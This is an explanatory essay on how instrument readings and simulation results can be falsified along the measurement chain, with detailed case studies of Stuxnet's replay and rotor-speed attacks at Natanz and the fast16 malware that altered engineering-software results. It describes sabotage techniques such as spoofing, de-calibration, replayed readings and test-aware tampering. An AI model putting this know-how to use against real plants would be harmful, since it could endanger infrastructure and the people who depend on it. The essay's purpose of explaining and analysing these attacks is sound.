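# Falsified instrument readings and whether physical reality can still check what we are told

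## How a reading reaches a decision-maker and where it can be falsified

People who make decisions about technical matters usually depend on advisers who know far more than they do. A minister who asks whether a chemical plant is safe cannot follow the chief engineer's calculations, and if he explains them more simply, she still has to take his word for it. To check him, she needs information that he did not supply, most often from an instrument. An engineer who wants to mislead her, or a saboteur who wants to mislead them both, therefore has a reason to falsify the reading by deliberately making it differ from the true value.

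In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence of whether to trust that expert. Novices can sometimes judge the record themselves, because a claim that only an expert can assess from one standpoint may be easy for anyone to check from another. In 2000 an ordinary resident of Santa Fe could only guess whether an eclipse would darken the city on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a car owner who could never have named the right repair can see that the engine runs again, and luck is a poor explanation because the mechanic had to choose among a great many possible repairs. Goldman did not think this solved everything. A juror cannot look up the records of rival witnesses, and a second expert who simply adopts the first's opinion adds no evidence.

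In Goldman's examples the novice sees the outcome herself, but a government cannot directly see most of what it needs to know. Nobody can see the pressure inside a steel tank, for example, so people rely on a number on a screen. The measurement chain is everything between a physical quantity and the person who relies on its value.

### From the tank to the screen

Suppose the tank's safe limit is 10 bar and the pressure inside is 12, but someone wants the minister to see a reading of 9. The ground truth, the actual state of the world that the reading should report, is 12 bar.

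The chain begins with a sensor, in which a thin diaphragm bends under pressure and electronics convert the bending into an electrical signal. If 0 to 16 bar gives 4 to 20 milliamps, each bar adds one milliamp and 12 bar produces 16. A falsifier can change what reaches the sensor without touching the sensor itself, for instance by holding the short pipe between tank and sensor at 9 bar. The sensor then correctly reports the pressure at its own face. This is called spoofing, and it also works on far more complex instruments. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of how computer-controlled machines fail, describes false satellite signals that mislead a navigation system and a single acoustic tone that makes a drone's gyroscope resonate until the drone becomes unstable. Neither attack alters any software, so defences that look for tampered software will not detect them.

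A calibration table converts a sensor's signal, such as 16 milliamps, into a pressure. Technicians draw up the table by applying known pressures and recording the signal for each. If someone rewrites the table so that each milliamp above 4 counts for three quarters of a bar, a 16-milliamp signal will be read as 9 bar even though the sensor is working properly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology points out in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that many modern sensors accept new settings over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. Software that plants install only to keep track of their instruments can often reconfigure them too.

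The reading next goes to the controller, or PLC, a small industrial computer that compares the pressure with a target and opens or closes valves to match it. A falsifier here can replace the value in memory before anything else receives it. NIST also lists altered alarm thresholds among the possible changes, and these don't require a false reading. If the threshold is raised from 10 to 15 bar, a true reading of 12 bar no longer sounds the alarm. Controllers are an attractive target because the same device drives the valves and reports the result. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, records that the Stuxnet worm exploited this by replaying earlier process readings.

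Networks carry values from the sensor to the controller and on to the control room. According to NIST, many industrial protocols have no authentication at any level, and most have no built-in check that a message arrived unchanged. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a review of control-system security, uses *y* for the measurement that leaves the sensor and *ỹ* for the one that arrives. Without an attack, the two are equal, apart from ordinary transmission problems. Under attack, *ỹ* = *y* + *a*, where the attacker chooses *a*; for the tank, *a* is −3 bar. An attacker may be able to reach the network without entering the building. In 2000, a man whom an Australian local government had turned down for a job used a radio transmitter to break into the controls of its sewage system on as many as 46 occasions. According to NIST, he altered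 data for particular pumping stations and released about 264,000 gallons of raw sewage.

A database then stores the readings, often for years, and automatic links copy them into other databases. Altered records mislead the inspector who asks in December how often the pressure passed 10 bar in June, but not the operator on duty, who has already seen the live value. People or programs then average, filter and model the stored data. An analyst who discards every value above 10 bar as an outlier can produce a reassuring weekly average from correct records.

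The last link is the operator display, the screens staff use to monitor and control the plant. A falsified display can show 9 bar when the reading at every earlier link is 12. It can also show false alarms, and NIST describes floods of them that draw staff away from the real problem. MITRE warns that operators who trust a manipulated view may themselves issue the command that causes the damage.

The earlier a reading is falsified on its way to the decision-maker, the fewer links in the chain still hold the true value, because every link after the alteration receives the false one.

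| Altered link | Where the 12 bar can still be found |
|---|---|
| Signal reaching the sensor | Nowhere in the chain; only in the tank and on gauges with their own connection to it |
| Calibration table | The sensor's raw electrical signal |
| Value in the controller | The signal arriving at the controller |
| Network message to the control room | The controller's memory |
| Stored record | Backups, printouts and copies made before the change |
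| Analysis | The stored readings |
| Display | The database and everything before it |

The table covers only the case of one alteration at one link. A falsifier with wider access can also remove evidence of the alteration. Some evidence disappears on its own because a controller's memory may hold a value for only a moment.

The plant manager can also mislead the minister while leaving every link intact. The manager learns when the inspectors are coming, lowers the pressure to 9 bar that morning and raises it to 12 after they leave. Their reading is true, but it is wrong to infer from it what the pressure is during the rest of the year. Software can do the same by recognising test conditions and changing the machine's behaviour while they last. Better sensors and tighter network security don't prevent this. The inspectors need to measure at a time, or in a way, that neither the manager nor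 the software can distinguish from ordinary operation.

### Faults and deceptions

Readings can also be wrong by accident. A sensor can drift, adding a slowly growing bias that staff may overlook for months, or an operator can type 100 instead of 10. Engineers' methods for handling such faults rely largely on the fact that faults in separate instruments are mostly uncorrelated. Two gauges of different makes on the same tank will rarely drift by the same amount in the same month, so comparing them shows that something is wrong. Faults also do not adapt to new checks, so if the operator fits a third gauge, the drifting gauge will keep drifting in the same way.

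Neither assumption is safe against a person. Someone who wants the minister to see 9 bar will set both gauges to 9 if he can, and on hearing of a third he will try to deal with that too. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) draws the line in the same place: faults follow the laws of physics and the properties of the equipment, whereas an intelligent adversary designs an attack and need not imitate any natural pattern of wear. NIST's list of threats reflects the difference. For equipment failures it asks only about the range of effects; for adversaries it asks about capability, intent and targeting. (Usage varies. Bulusu files attacks under "adversarial faults", which blurs a distinction that matters a good deal to anyone deciding whom to believe.)

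The word "mostly" is needed because instruments that nobody has tampered with sometimes fail together. Gauges from one batch can share a defect, and a broken cooling system can upset every processor in a cabinet. But overheated electronics don't tend to produce the particular errors that make a dangerous tank look safe. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) cites a case in which attackers pumped water out of an irrigation system and corrupted the water-level readings to hide the loss. They had to plan the false readings to cancel the drop in level, whereas a leak alone would have shown up as a falling level and a bad sensor alone as a wrong level in a full channel.

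Faults and attacks can be very hard to tell apart from the readings alone. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) notes that an adversary can imitate a fault or coordinate several. A wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong remedy, such as replacing a sensor while an intruder remains in the system. Automatic checks are also vulnerable because they compare each reading with an expected value, and noise means the two almost never match exactly. Operators therefore choose an alarm threshold, *τ*, low enough to catch trouble but high enough to avoid constant false alarms. A careful attacker can stay within the margin left for noise. Anand and colleagues define a stealthy attack as one that keeps the detector's output at or below *τ*.

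How much an attacker must know depends on the method. Teixeira and colleagues observe that a replay attack, in which someone records genuine readings and shows them again later, requires no knowledge of how the plant works, only the access needed to record and replace data. A covert attack, at the other extreme, requires full knowledge of the plant, its controller and its detector. According to Anand and colleagues, such an attack is provably undetectable if the attacker controls both the sensor channels and the channels that carry orders to valves and pumps. They treat full knowledge as a worst case, and say that a real adversary may have only part of it or none. The proof applies only to a detector that relies on those channels, so it does not cover checks made outside them, such as a technician walking to the tank and reading a dial.

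### Authentic readings and true readings

Cryptography closes some of these openings. Authentication is cryptographic proof that data came from a given device and that nobody changed them afterwards. MITRE recommends it for the protocols that control plants, using digital signatures or similar codes. If the device signs every reading, an intruder on the network who lacks the key cannot change 12 bar to 9 without the recipient noticing.

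An authentic reading can still be false. If the pressure at the sensor is 9 bar, a sensor with a signing chip will sign 9 bar, and the signature will be valid even if the pressure in the rest of the system is different. A reading can also be true but unauthenticated, such as one that a night watchman reads off a dial and phones in. A signature protects a value only from the moment of signing. That protection is useful to treaty inspectors, who sign sensor data in another state's facilities.

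Signing a reading also does not restrain whoever holds the key. Teixeira and colleagues give the usual definition of data integrity as the absence of *unauthorised* change. If the plant's own management alters a reading before signing it, the change is authorised, and the signature does not protect the minister. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2012 paper on the limits of attack detection, argues that information-security methods such as authentication and cryptography are inadequate to protect such systems.

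MITRE also recommends an out-of-band channel, a separate line of communication for checking the data sent over the main one. A second cable from the same sensor can reveal tampering on the first cable, but detecting a false signal at the sensor itself requires a second sensor with its own connection to the tank.

### What calibration guarantees

Measurement scientists base trust in a number on its *metrological traceability*. The field's international vocabulary, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines this as a property of a measurement result whereby the result "can be related to a reference through ...", each of which contributes to the measurement uncertainty.

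In the calibration chain NIST outlines, an instrument company sends its best gauge to NIST, which measures it against the national standard and returns it with a report of the results and their uncertainty. The company uses that gauge to maintain a working standard, which it uses to calibrate the gauges it sells. After a suitable interval, the customer sends the gauge back to be recalibrated. A few documented comparisons thus connect the sensor on the tank to the international definition of pressure, so "12 bar" means the same in every plant that keeps up these calibrations.

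Traceability provides a real but limited guarantee. JCGM notes that it does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose, or that there are no mistakes. Under its policy on metrological traceability, NIST vouches only for results that it provides itself, directly or through an official programme; any other provider must support its own claim. People have evidently tried to use NIST's name to support such claims, since NIST warns in its 2019 calibration guidance that a NIST test number is not evidence that another organisation's measured value is traceable.

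Both JCGM and NIST write about error and uncertainty rather than lying, and their definitions of traceability assume a good deal of honesty. A documented chain of calibrations supports a reading only if the certificate is truthful and the gauge on the tank is the one it names, with the settings it had on the day of calibration. If a technician calibrated the sensor in March and someone rewrote its calibration table in April, the March certificate remains accurate but is no evidence that the minister's May reading is correct. Under NIST's policy, the user of a result must assess whether a claim of traceability is valid. Here the user is the minister, who may be poorly placed to do so, since she turned to the instrument because she could not assess her engineer's claims.

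### Three questions

For any case of falsified readings, we can ask which link the falsifier altered, which evidence stayed outside his reach, and how the truth came out. The altered link shows which later records are worthless, however many of them agree, because agreement is persuasive only when the records' errors are at least partly independent. Evidence outside his reach may be a gauge on a separate pipe, an old backup or the dented tank itself. Anything he could have changed does not count, even if he never tried. If the truth came out through a check built for the purpose, rather than by luck, the same check can be built elsewhere. The answers to this last question come from a skewed sample, because we can study only the falsifications that someone discovered.

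## Stuxnet at Natanz: recorded readings replayed during an attack

Stuxnet was a malicious computer program built to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Current and former officials, speaking anonymously, told the New York Times that the United States and Israel had written it. The Irish Times' *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks* carried their account in 2012. Stuxnet is the standard example of a replay attack, but its makers attacked the centrifuges in two different ways, some years apart, and popular accounts tend to merge them.

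### A plant that expected breakages

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride at very high speed, which drives the heavier uranium isotope towards the rotor wall and leaves the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in the lighter one. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so Natanz piped 164 of them together into a cascade of 15 stages. Gas entered at the tenth stage, and enriched gas (the product) left at one end and depleted gas (the tails) at the other.

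The centrifuge was the IR-1, based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. According to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), a technical analysis of both attacks, Iran never ran the IR-1 reliably but could build centrifuges faster than they broke. The plant therefore relied on a protection system to keep working while individual machines failed. Each centrifuge had three fast valves on its pipes, and when vibration indicated a problem with a rotor, the system shut the valves to isolate the machine. It had to act within milliseconds because a crashing rotor sends out a pulse of hot gas that can destroy neighbouring centrifuges (Institute for Science and International Security, *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1*, 2013). The centrifuge's dot on the control-room screens then turned from green to grey. An official press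 photograph from 2008 shows two grey dots, which Iran apparently saw no reason to hide.

Isolating several centrifuges in one stage raises the pressure there, because the same amount of gas has fewer machines to flow through. Iran's engineers therefore gave each stage an exhaust valve. A small pressure controller opened the valve when the reading passed a set limit, letting the surplus gas escape into a dump system.

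The pressure matters because an IR-1 runs at close to a vacuum, and extra gas puts more stress on the spinning rotor. If the pressure rises far enough, the uranium hexafluoride turns solid. Langner puts this point at about 100 millibar at room temperature; the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, puts it at 130 torr, or about 173 millibar. The institute estimates that the gas at the rotor wall is normally at 20 to 30 torr, so five times the usual pressure would bring it close to or past the point of turning solid. The solid would collect unevenly on the rotor, which could then wobble and strike its casing.

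### The overpressure attack

In November 2007 somebody submitted a file to a public virus-scanning service, where it drew no particular attention. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, identified the file as the oldest version of Stuxnet that anyone has analysed. This version infected the large Siemens controllers that ran the protection system. Each controller handled up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

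The attack code placed itself between the controller's normal program and the electrical signals from sensors and to valves. For weeks it passed the signals on unchanged while it waited for the plant to settle. Among other conditions, the exhaust and other auxiliary valves had to stay still for 300 successive snapshots, and either at least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days or all of them for a combined total of more than 297 days. Waiting also made the recording convincing, since readings from a plant starting up would have looked wrong when replayed an hour later.

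The code then recorded the incoming values 21 times, one second apart, and replayed them in a loop until the attack ended. An attack could last a little over two hours, long enough for the loop to repeat more than 340 times. Real readings never repeat exactly, and engineers have since developed ways to detect a replay, but a person glancing at a screen of slightly changing numbers would be unlikely to notice the loop.

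The recording went to the controller's normal program as well as to the operators. The program kept running throughout the attack, compared the old pressures with its limits and detected no fault. It sent its usual commands to the valves, but the attack code discarded those commands. The alarms also worked from the recorded values, so an operator who checked the screen against them would have found that they agreed. This is a shared compromise, in which one act of tampering falsifies several readings because they pass through the same component, in this case the controller. According to Symantec, the code also blocked operators' attempts to change valve settings.

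Meanwhile the code shut the protective valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade it attacked. It closed off every machine in the first two and last two stages, so gas could not leave, but none in the feed stage, where gas continued to enter. Pressure rose in the machines that were still open.

In Langner's analysis of the plant, replaying recorded readings would not have been enough. Small pressure controllers operated the exhaust valves using their own sensors, not the values in the main controller's memory. As the pressure rose, they would have opened the valves and spoiled the attack. Langner concludes, "with some uncertainty left", that the attackers used de-calibration. The code could rewrite each pressure controller's calibration table so that any signal, however high, came out as normal. The sensors on the main feed, product and tails pipes would have had to be de-calibrated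 too. Otherwise, with the outlets shut, they would have shown too much pressure at one end and too little at the other, which would have set off an alarm and closed the feed.

If he is right, the attackers falsified readings at two links in the measurement chain. The replay changed values in the main controller, but the signals arriving there still carried the true ones. De-calibration altered the pressure reading one link earlier, so only the raw electrical signal from the sensor was still correct.

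His inference is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the Symantec report. McDonald and colleagues found that the code monitored a pressure sensor near the feed stage and moved to its final phase if the reading rose above five times the expected value. A sensor whose readings all came out as normal could never have met that condition. Perhaps the code had access to the uncorrected signal, or perhaps it moved on when its time limit of about two hours ran out. The two sides also disagree about what some of the valves did. McDonald and colleagues describe a set of up to 25 auxiliary valves as controlling the flow into or out of a stage or the whole cascade. Langner's firm, the Langner Group, argues from pictures of the control-room screens that the first fifteen were relief valves for excess pressure. In that case, the attack could work only if those valves stayed shut.

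Nobody outside the operation knows how much damage this version did. McDonald and colleagues think it was meant to raise the pressure fivefold, at which point the gas might solidify. Langner thinks the attackers took care to avoid that, because hundreds of centrifuges failing together would have led Iranian engineers to the cause fairly quickly. He suggests the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that the rotors would break early, though not necessarily during the attack. A rotor that broke a week later would have done so at normal pressure, and nothing in the plant's records would have connected the failure to the two hours of high pressure.

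The Institute for Science and International Security calculates that one attack might destroy up to 30 machines in a cascade, or about 18 per cent, if those in the feed stage survived. It also notes that up to 20 per cent of centrifuges crashed when the plant was first starting up. The figures are close enough that an attack could explain the crashes, but the institute concedes that incompetent operation could explain them equally well.

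### The rotor-speed attack

The next known version dates from June 2009. It attacked the rotor speed controls instead of the pressure. A smaller Siemens controller set the speed by sending instructions to frequency converters, which are programmable power supplies for the centrifuge motors.

Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) describes the sequence. The code monitored the drives for about 13 days to confirm that they were running at the expected speeds. It then raised them to 1,410 hertz, or 84,600 revolutions a minute, when an IR-1 normally turns at about 63,000. After 15 minutes, the plant returned to normal. About 27 days later, the code lowered the drives to 2 hertz, or 120 revolutions a minute, and then brought them back up, which took 50 minutes in all. The two attacks continued to alternate.

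Excess speed strains the rotor wall. Slowing the rotor down and speeding it up again is also dangerous, because it passes through speeds at which it resonates and can break. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that 1,410 hertz was very close to the speed at which the aluminium rotor would fly apart. But they doubted that the rotors reached that speed in 15 minutes, and thought that the slowdown might have lowered the speed by less than 200 hertz before the attack ended. The rotors therefore may not have reached the speeds ordered in the attackers' code.

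The 21-second recording belonged to the pressure attack, but the popular version of the story places it in the speed attack. An account that the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted in *More Stuxnet News* in January 2011 says the program played normal readings to the operators while the centrifuges tore themselves apart, and compares this to a bank heist in which the guards watch an old security tape. Langner, who had helped to uncover the recording code in 2010, calls placing the recording in the speed attack the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. The mistake is understandable because the samples that analysts took apart in 2010 contained a working speed attack alongside a disabled copy of the pressure attack, including its recording. Symantec did not publish its analysis of the earlier version, in which the pressure attack was complete, until 2013.

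According to Langner, the speed attack worked much more simply, by suspending the controller's normal program. A screen showing rotor speeds would have read them from the controller's memory, which the normal program updated. With that program stopped, the screen would have kept showing the last values from before the attack, so the attackers did not need to supply false ones. An operator might have questioned a pressure reading that stayed frozen for 50 minutes, because pressure fluctuates, but he would have expected rotor speed to stay constant.

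In its dossier, Symantec agrees that the code halted the normal program, but says Stuxnet also recorded the drives' earlier frequencies and played them back to WinCC, Siemens's monitoring software, during the sabotage. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Langner denies that the controller replayed its input signals, as it did in the pressure attack, while Symantec describes a replay on the Windows computers. There, Stuxnet had replaced the library file that Siemens software used to communicate with the controllers. McDonald and colleagues list the library functions that each version intercepted, and several whose names suggest reading and writing a controller's variables appear only in the later versions. This fits Symantec's claim but doesn't prove it. Langner is not sure that Natanz used WinCC to watch the drives, since he could find no WinCC screen in footage of the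 control rooms.

On either account, a screen would have shown a normal speed. A second replay may have occurred closer to the display, but the famous loop of sensor values was part of the pressure attack.

The substituted library file also hid the attack from any engineer who suspected the controller itself. If he used an infected computer to read back the controller's main program, he received a copy from which Stuxnet had removed its own additions. He needed an uninfected computer to see the program that was actually running. Langner believes that experienced engineers would eventually have noticed that something was blocking the normal program for up to an hour at a time, but that they would first have needed a clue that the trouble lay in rotor speed.

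### Damage without a cause

Staff could still discover broken centrifuges during the speed attack, whatever readings the screens showed, because the protection system was still working. Langner points out that the attackers made no attempt to disable it, although they had the code to do so. If a rotor cracked, the system would isolate the centrifuge, its dot on the screen would turn grey, and somebody would have to replace it.

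Langner thinks that staff in the cascade hall should have been able to hear 164 centrifuges slow almost to a standstill and speed up again, provided they had taken off their ear protection. The code could also synchronise the attack across up to six cascades, which would have made the change more obvious. But if Albright and colleagues are right about the slowdown, the rotors never fell much below 860 hertz. Assuming that the pitch of the noise follows rotor speed, it would have dropped by three or four semitones at most, which someone wearing ear protection could easily miss.

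Apart from the plant's own staff, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, had the best evidence. Its inspectors regularly counted the cascades Iran had installed and noted which were enriching uranium. They were monitoring Iran's nuclear programme and did not know they might be documenting sabotage. Albright and colleagues used these counts to follow module A26, a group of 18 cascades. Twelve were enriching in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. By late January 2010, Iran had disconnected eleven of the 18.

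The inspectors also had cameras in the plant. Warrick reports in the Washington Post article *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* that the cameras recorded workers hauling away crate after crate of broken equipment. Iran removed more than a tenth of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges between late 2009 and the following spring, and hundreds of new ones arrived.

Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, and inferred that these had broken. Officials close to the IAEA told them that as many as 10 per cent of the machines could fail in an ordinary year, which would be up to 870 of the nearly 8,700 installed at the peak. Natanz may therefore have lost slightly more centrifuges within months than it might have lost in a bad year without sabotage. Engineers used to replacing broken centrifuges might have taken some time to be sure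 that anything unusual was happening.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Officials in the Irish Times report said that when a few machines failed, the Iranians would shut down a whole group of 164 to look for sabotage, and that camera images showed them carting away centrifuges that had seemed to work. A count of removals would include these. But if the staff replaced broken machines quickly between two inspections, the inspectors' figures might not show the loss. The same officials date the loss of just under 1,000 centrifuges to the summer of 2010, after Stuxnet had become public. The inspectors' figures fit the earlier date better, since they show the collapse in the winter of 2009–10, and the IAEA's report of November 2010 listed about 1,000 more centrifuges enriching than before.

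The counts don't establish whether Stuxnet was responsible. Albright and colleagues thought module A26 might have contained a batch of badly made centrifuges, but this didn't explain why the machines had run for so long before failing. As evidence for Stuxnet, they noted that the code returned the drives to 1,064 hertz after the slowdown. In 2008, an official from a government tracking the programme had told their institute that this was the IR-1's nominal frequency. The match is strong evidence of what the attackers were targeting, but much weaker evidence of what the attack affected. The speed attack worked only on two makes of frequency converter, and the IAEA did not know which makes Natanz used.

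The institute later became more confident. Albright and Stricker wrote in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* that Stuxnet "likely destroyed 1,000 centrifuges". Langner was still cautious in 2013. He wrote that nobody had published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems in the 2009 inspection reports could in theory have had a completely different cause.

If outsiders with the code in front of them could not be sure, the operators were in a far worse position. They knew that rotors were breaking, and their instruments showed normal pressures and speeds. Someone who trusts those readings has good reason to blame the rotors or the people who assembled them. Showing normal readings did not hide the damage, but it ruled out the correct explanation and made several wrong ones more likely. One of the people behind the early attacks told the New York Times that the Iranians were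 meant to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. Another official said that Iran had fired people. Langner found this plausible when the report came out, since much of the enrichment process depended on manual input and many of the effects would have looked like operator error. (Going back to the design calculations isn't always a safe way out either, as fast16, a program that altered the results of engineering software, shows.)

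According to the same report, word went round the IAEA that the Iranians distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. The story is second-hand, but the idea was sound, because Stuxnet could not alter what these observers said. They could report a wrecked centrifuge and perhaps a change in the noise, but not the pressure inside a sealed pipe. Unless they had a gauge that did not depend on the infected controllers, they could add little about why the machine had failed.

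### How the code came to light

The anti-virus industry discovered Stuxnet; neither the broken rotors nor the inspectors' figures led anyone to it. The attackers' own choices made the discovery possible. The 2007 version spread only through infected project files for Siemens software and looked, in Langner's words, "pretty much like a legitimate or, worst case, pirated" one. He suspects that the attackers later lost their direct route into the plant, because the new version could spread by itself through local networks and USB sticks. To do this, it exploited several previously unknown flaws in Windows and used stolen digital certificates to pose as legitimate software. The exploits and certificates made it far more conspicuous. In 2010 VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian anti-virus company, found it and alerted the rest of the industry.

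How Stuxnet spread to computers all over the world is disputed. Officials cited by The New York Times blamed a programming error that let it escape from Natanz on an engineer's computer, which had picked it up while connected to the centrifuges. Langner says this is technically impossible, because an infected controller held only the attack code, not the part that infects computers. He thinks contractors who worked at Natanz carried it to their other clients on their laptops.

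Once analysts had a copy of Stuxnet, they could find evidence that was missing from the plant's readings. In Langner's laboratory, an infected monitoring computer queried the controllers every five seconds for data that Stuxnet had put there. He thinks anyone at Natanz who had examined this traffic thoroughly would have known within hours that something was wrong, but it is not clear that anyone did. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in November 2010 that Iranian vigilance had caught the virus before it did any harm, but within a week President Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team had run no tests of its own that year and had followed his publications instead.

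The replay was discovered only because the attackers left the disabled pressure attack in the new version. Langner believes that without it, the 2007 file might never have been recognised for what it was.

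## fast16: altered results from engineering software

fast16, a sabotage program of about the same age as Stuxnet, spread through Windows networks and changed the results of simulation programs. Engineers use these programs to predict how a car will crumple or a structure will bear a load, often before there is anything to measure. Unlike Stuxnet, which hid physical damage behind normal readings, fast16 did not damage machines or tamper with sensors. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, gave the first public account of the program in *fast16* (2026).

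A simulation result is a prediction rather than a reading, but decision-makers depend on it in much the same way. fast16 altered results at the analysis stage of the measurement chain, so engineers could enter correct measurements and get a wrong answer with no sign of a fault.

Its two main components carry build dates of July and August 2005. Such dates can be forged, but these are believable because the code was made for Windows 2000 and XP and for simulation software of that period. SentinelLABS puts fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet, apparently counting from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. The gap was much smaller, because Stuxnet's makers were already registering internet addresses for it in November 2005, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, which draws on interviews with security researchers and a nuclear expert.

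### How the results changed

One part of fast16, the carrier, copied itself from computer to computer. The other was a driver, a small program that runs as part of Windows. It loaded at start-up and sat between the disk and the rest of the system. When someone opened a program, the driver could replace some of its instructions as they loaded into memory, leaving the file on the disk unchanged. Reinstalling the program would not have helped, because the driver would have altered the new copy as soon as it ran.

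The driver targeted very few programs. It searched only those built with Intel's compiler for the instruction sequences in a list of 101 rules. When SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period for the same patterns, fewer than ten files matched two or more. These were specialist tools for fields such as civil engineering and physics. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed two of the targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, commercial programs that simulate crashes, explosions and the behaviour of materials.

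Even in those two programs, most calculations were correct. The inserted code monitored each simulation and altered the results only if the simulation was a full-scale run involving high explosives and had passed a certain stage. A car maker simulating a crash on an infected computer would have received correct results.

Once the conditions were met, the code changed selected outputs. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis, reconstructs a routine with three regions. It leaves values unchanged in the first, reduces them by a linearly increasing proportion in the second, and reduces them by a fixed proportion in the third. For example, a program that calculates the stress in a tank's wall as the pressure inside rises could report the true stress up to 10 bar. Between 10 and 20 bar, the routine would multiply the true stress by 1 − 0.2 × (*p*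 − 10)/10, where *p* is the pressure in bar, and above 20 bar it would multiply it by 0.8. At 15 bar, a true stress of 150 units would be reported as 135, and at 20 bar, 200 would be reported as 160. The reported stress would still rise with pressure, and only a slight bend in the curve at 10 bar would show where the false values begin.

Symantec found three versions of the tampering. Two reduced the output gradually, but the third cut it immediately to a tenth of its normal value, which an engineer would have been more likely to notice.

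The malware's selectivity made the false results harder to discover. People usually test a simulation program on problems whose answers they already know, such as a textbook case or a staged crash with a real car. An infected computer would have passed those tests, giving engineers more reason to trust it with the work it was falsifying. Goldman's advice to judge an expert by past results assumes that the expert doesn't behave differently on the questions that matter most. The narrow targeting also left other users of the software unaffected, so an engineer who asked them would probably have heard that it worked well.

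### Repeating the calculation

An engineer who doubts a result can run the calculation again on another computer. Agreement is normally good evidence, as it is with two gauges on the same tank. Suppose she thinks the first result has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, and that an unrelated fault on the second computer would reproduce the same error only once in 1,000 times. If the two results match, the chance of error falls to about 1 in 9,000.

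fast16 removed the basis for that inference. The carrier looked for other Windows computers on the local network, copied itself to those with weak or default administrator passwords, and could install the driver there too. The second computer would then make the same alteration. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, the SentinelOne researcher who found the code, describes the outcome in NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?* as "the right wrong answer". Two computers altered in the same way agree whether the true answer is what they report or something else, so the chance of error is still 1 in 10 after the second run, and after the twentieth. The engineer, who doesn't know this, believes it is 1 in 9,000.

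She might have tried another version of the program instead. Symantec sorted the 101 rules into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. If the groups appear in the order they were written, the attackers added one for an older version after covering a newer one. Symantec suggests that users had noticed something odd and gone back to the older version, and that the attackers followed them. To do that, the attackers would have needed up-to-date information on what the engineers were using. But the order of the groups is weak evidence for this, and a second team that had never upgraded would explain it just as well.

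### Target, author and effect

Guerrero-Saade's first clue came from US National Security Agency (NSA) tools that were stolen and then published in 2017 by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. The tools included a list of driver names, with instructions for the agency's hackers on what to do if they found other people's software on a target computer. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". In 2019 he found a copy of the code on VirusTotal, a public virus-scanning service, where someone had uploaded it two years earlier, but he couldn't work out what it did. In 2026 his colleague Vitaly Kamluk reverse-engineered it in about two weeks and had AI models check his work. Even then, according to SentinelLABS, only one of VirusTotal's many anti-virus engines classed the carrier as malicious, and with limited confidence.

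The code shows which calculations it changed and under what conditions. From those conditions, Symantec concludes that the attackers were almost certainly trying to sabotage nuclear weapons research. This inference is strong because very little other work would have triggered the tampering. Earlier, SentinelLABS had also listed a Chinese structural design program and a water modelling program among the possible targets, and Reversemode had guessed that the attackers wanted to make materials look stronger than they were.

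The evidence that Iran was the target is more circumstantial. The physicist David Albright, whose institute also studied the damage at Natanz, told Zetter Zero Day that the timing and the access the attackers needed pointed to Iran, though he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. He says academic publications show that both simulation programs were in use in Iran at the time. US intelligence assessed in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before the build dates, but Albright thinks a much smaller programme continued with computer simulations. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) has described Iranian modelling studies that it considers likely violations of the 2015 nuclear agreement, but these studies are recent and provide little evidence of what anyone was running in 2005.

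The NSA's list suggests that the agency knew of fast16 and regarded it as friendly, which would fit an American or allied author, but the list does not identify one. When NPR asked the NSA and the CIA whether fast16 was theirs, neither confirmed nor denied it, and the Israeli military did not reply.

Guerrero-Saade is sure that fast16 was used, because otherwise he could not have found it. But Zetter Zero Day points out that the Shadow Brokers may have uploaded the only known copy, in which case it could have come from the NSA's files rather than a victim's computer. The list is better evidence that fast16 was used, since hackers need instructions only for software they might encounter.

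Neither SentinelLABS nor Symantec documents any damage, and Symantec says it "remains unclear" how the users reacted. It is also uncertain which way the false results would have misled them. Understating the stress on a weak tank makes it look safe, but understating a value that must be high for the design to work makes a good design look like a failure. Symantec's researchers and Albright told Zetter Zero Day that the engineers would have seen failures and wasted time trying to correct them. In its written analysis, Symantec is more cautious, allowing for false failures, false successes or results that looked odd. In its test, reducing one value pushed another above its correct level.

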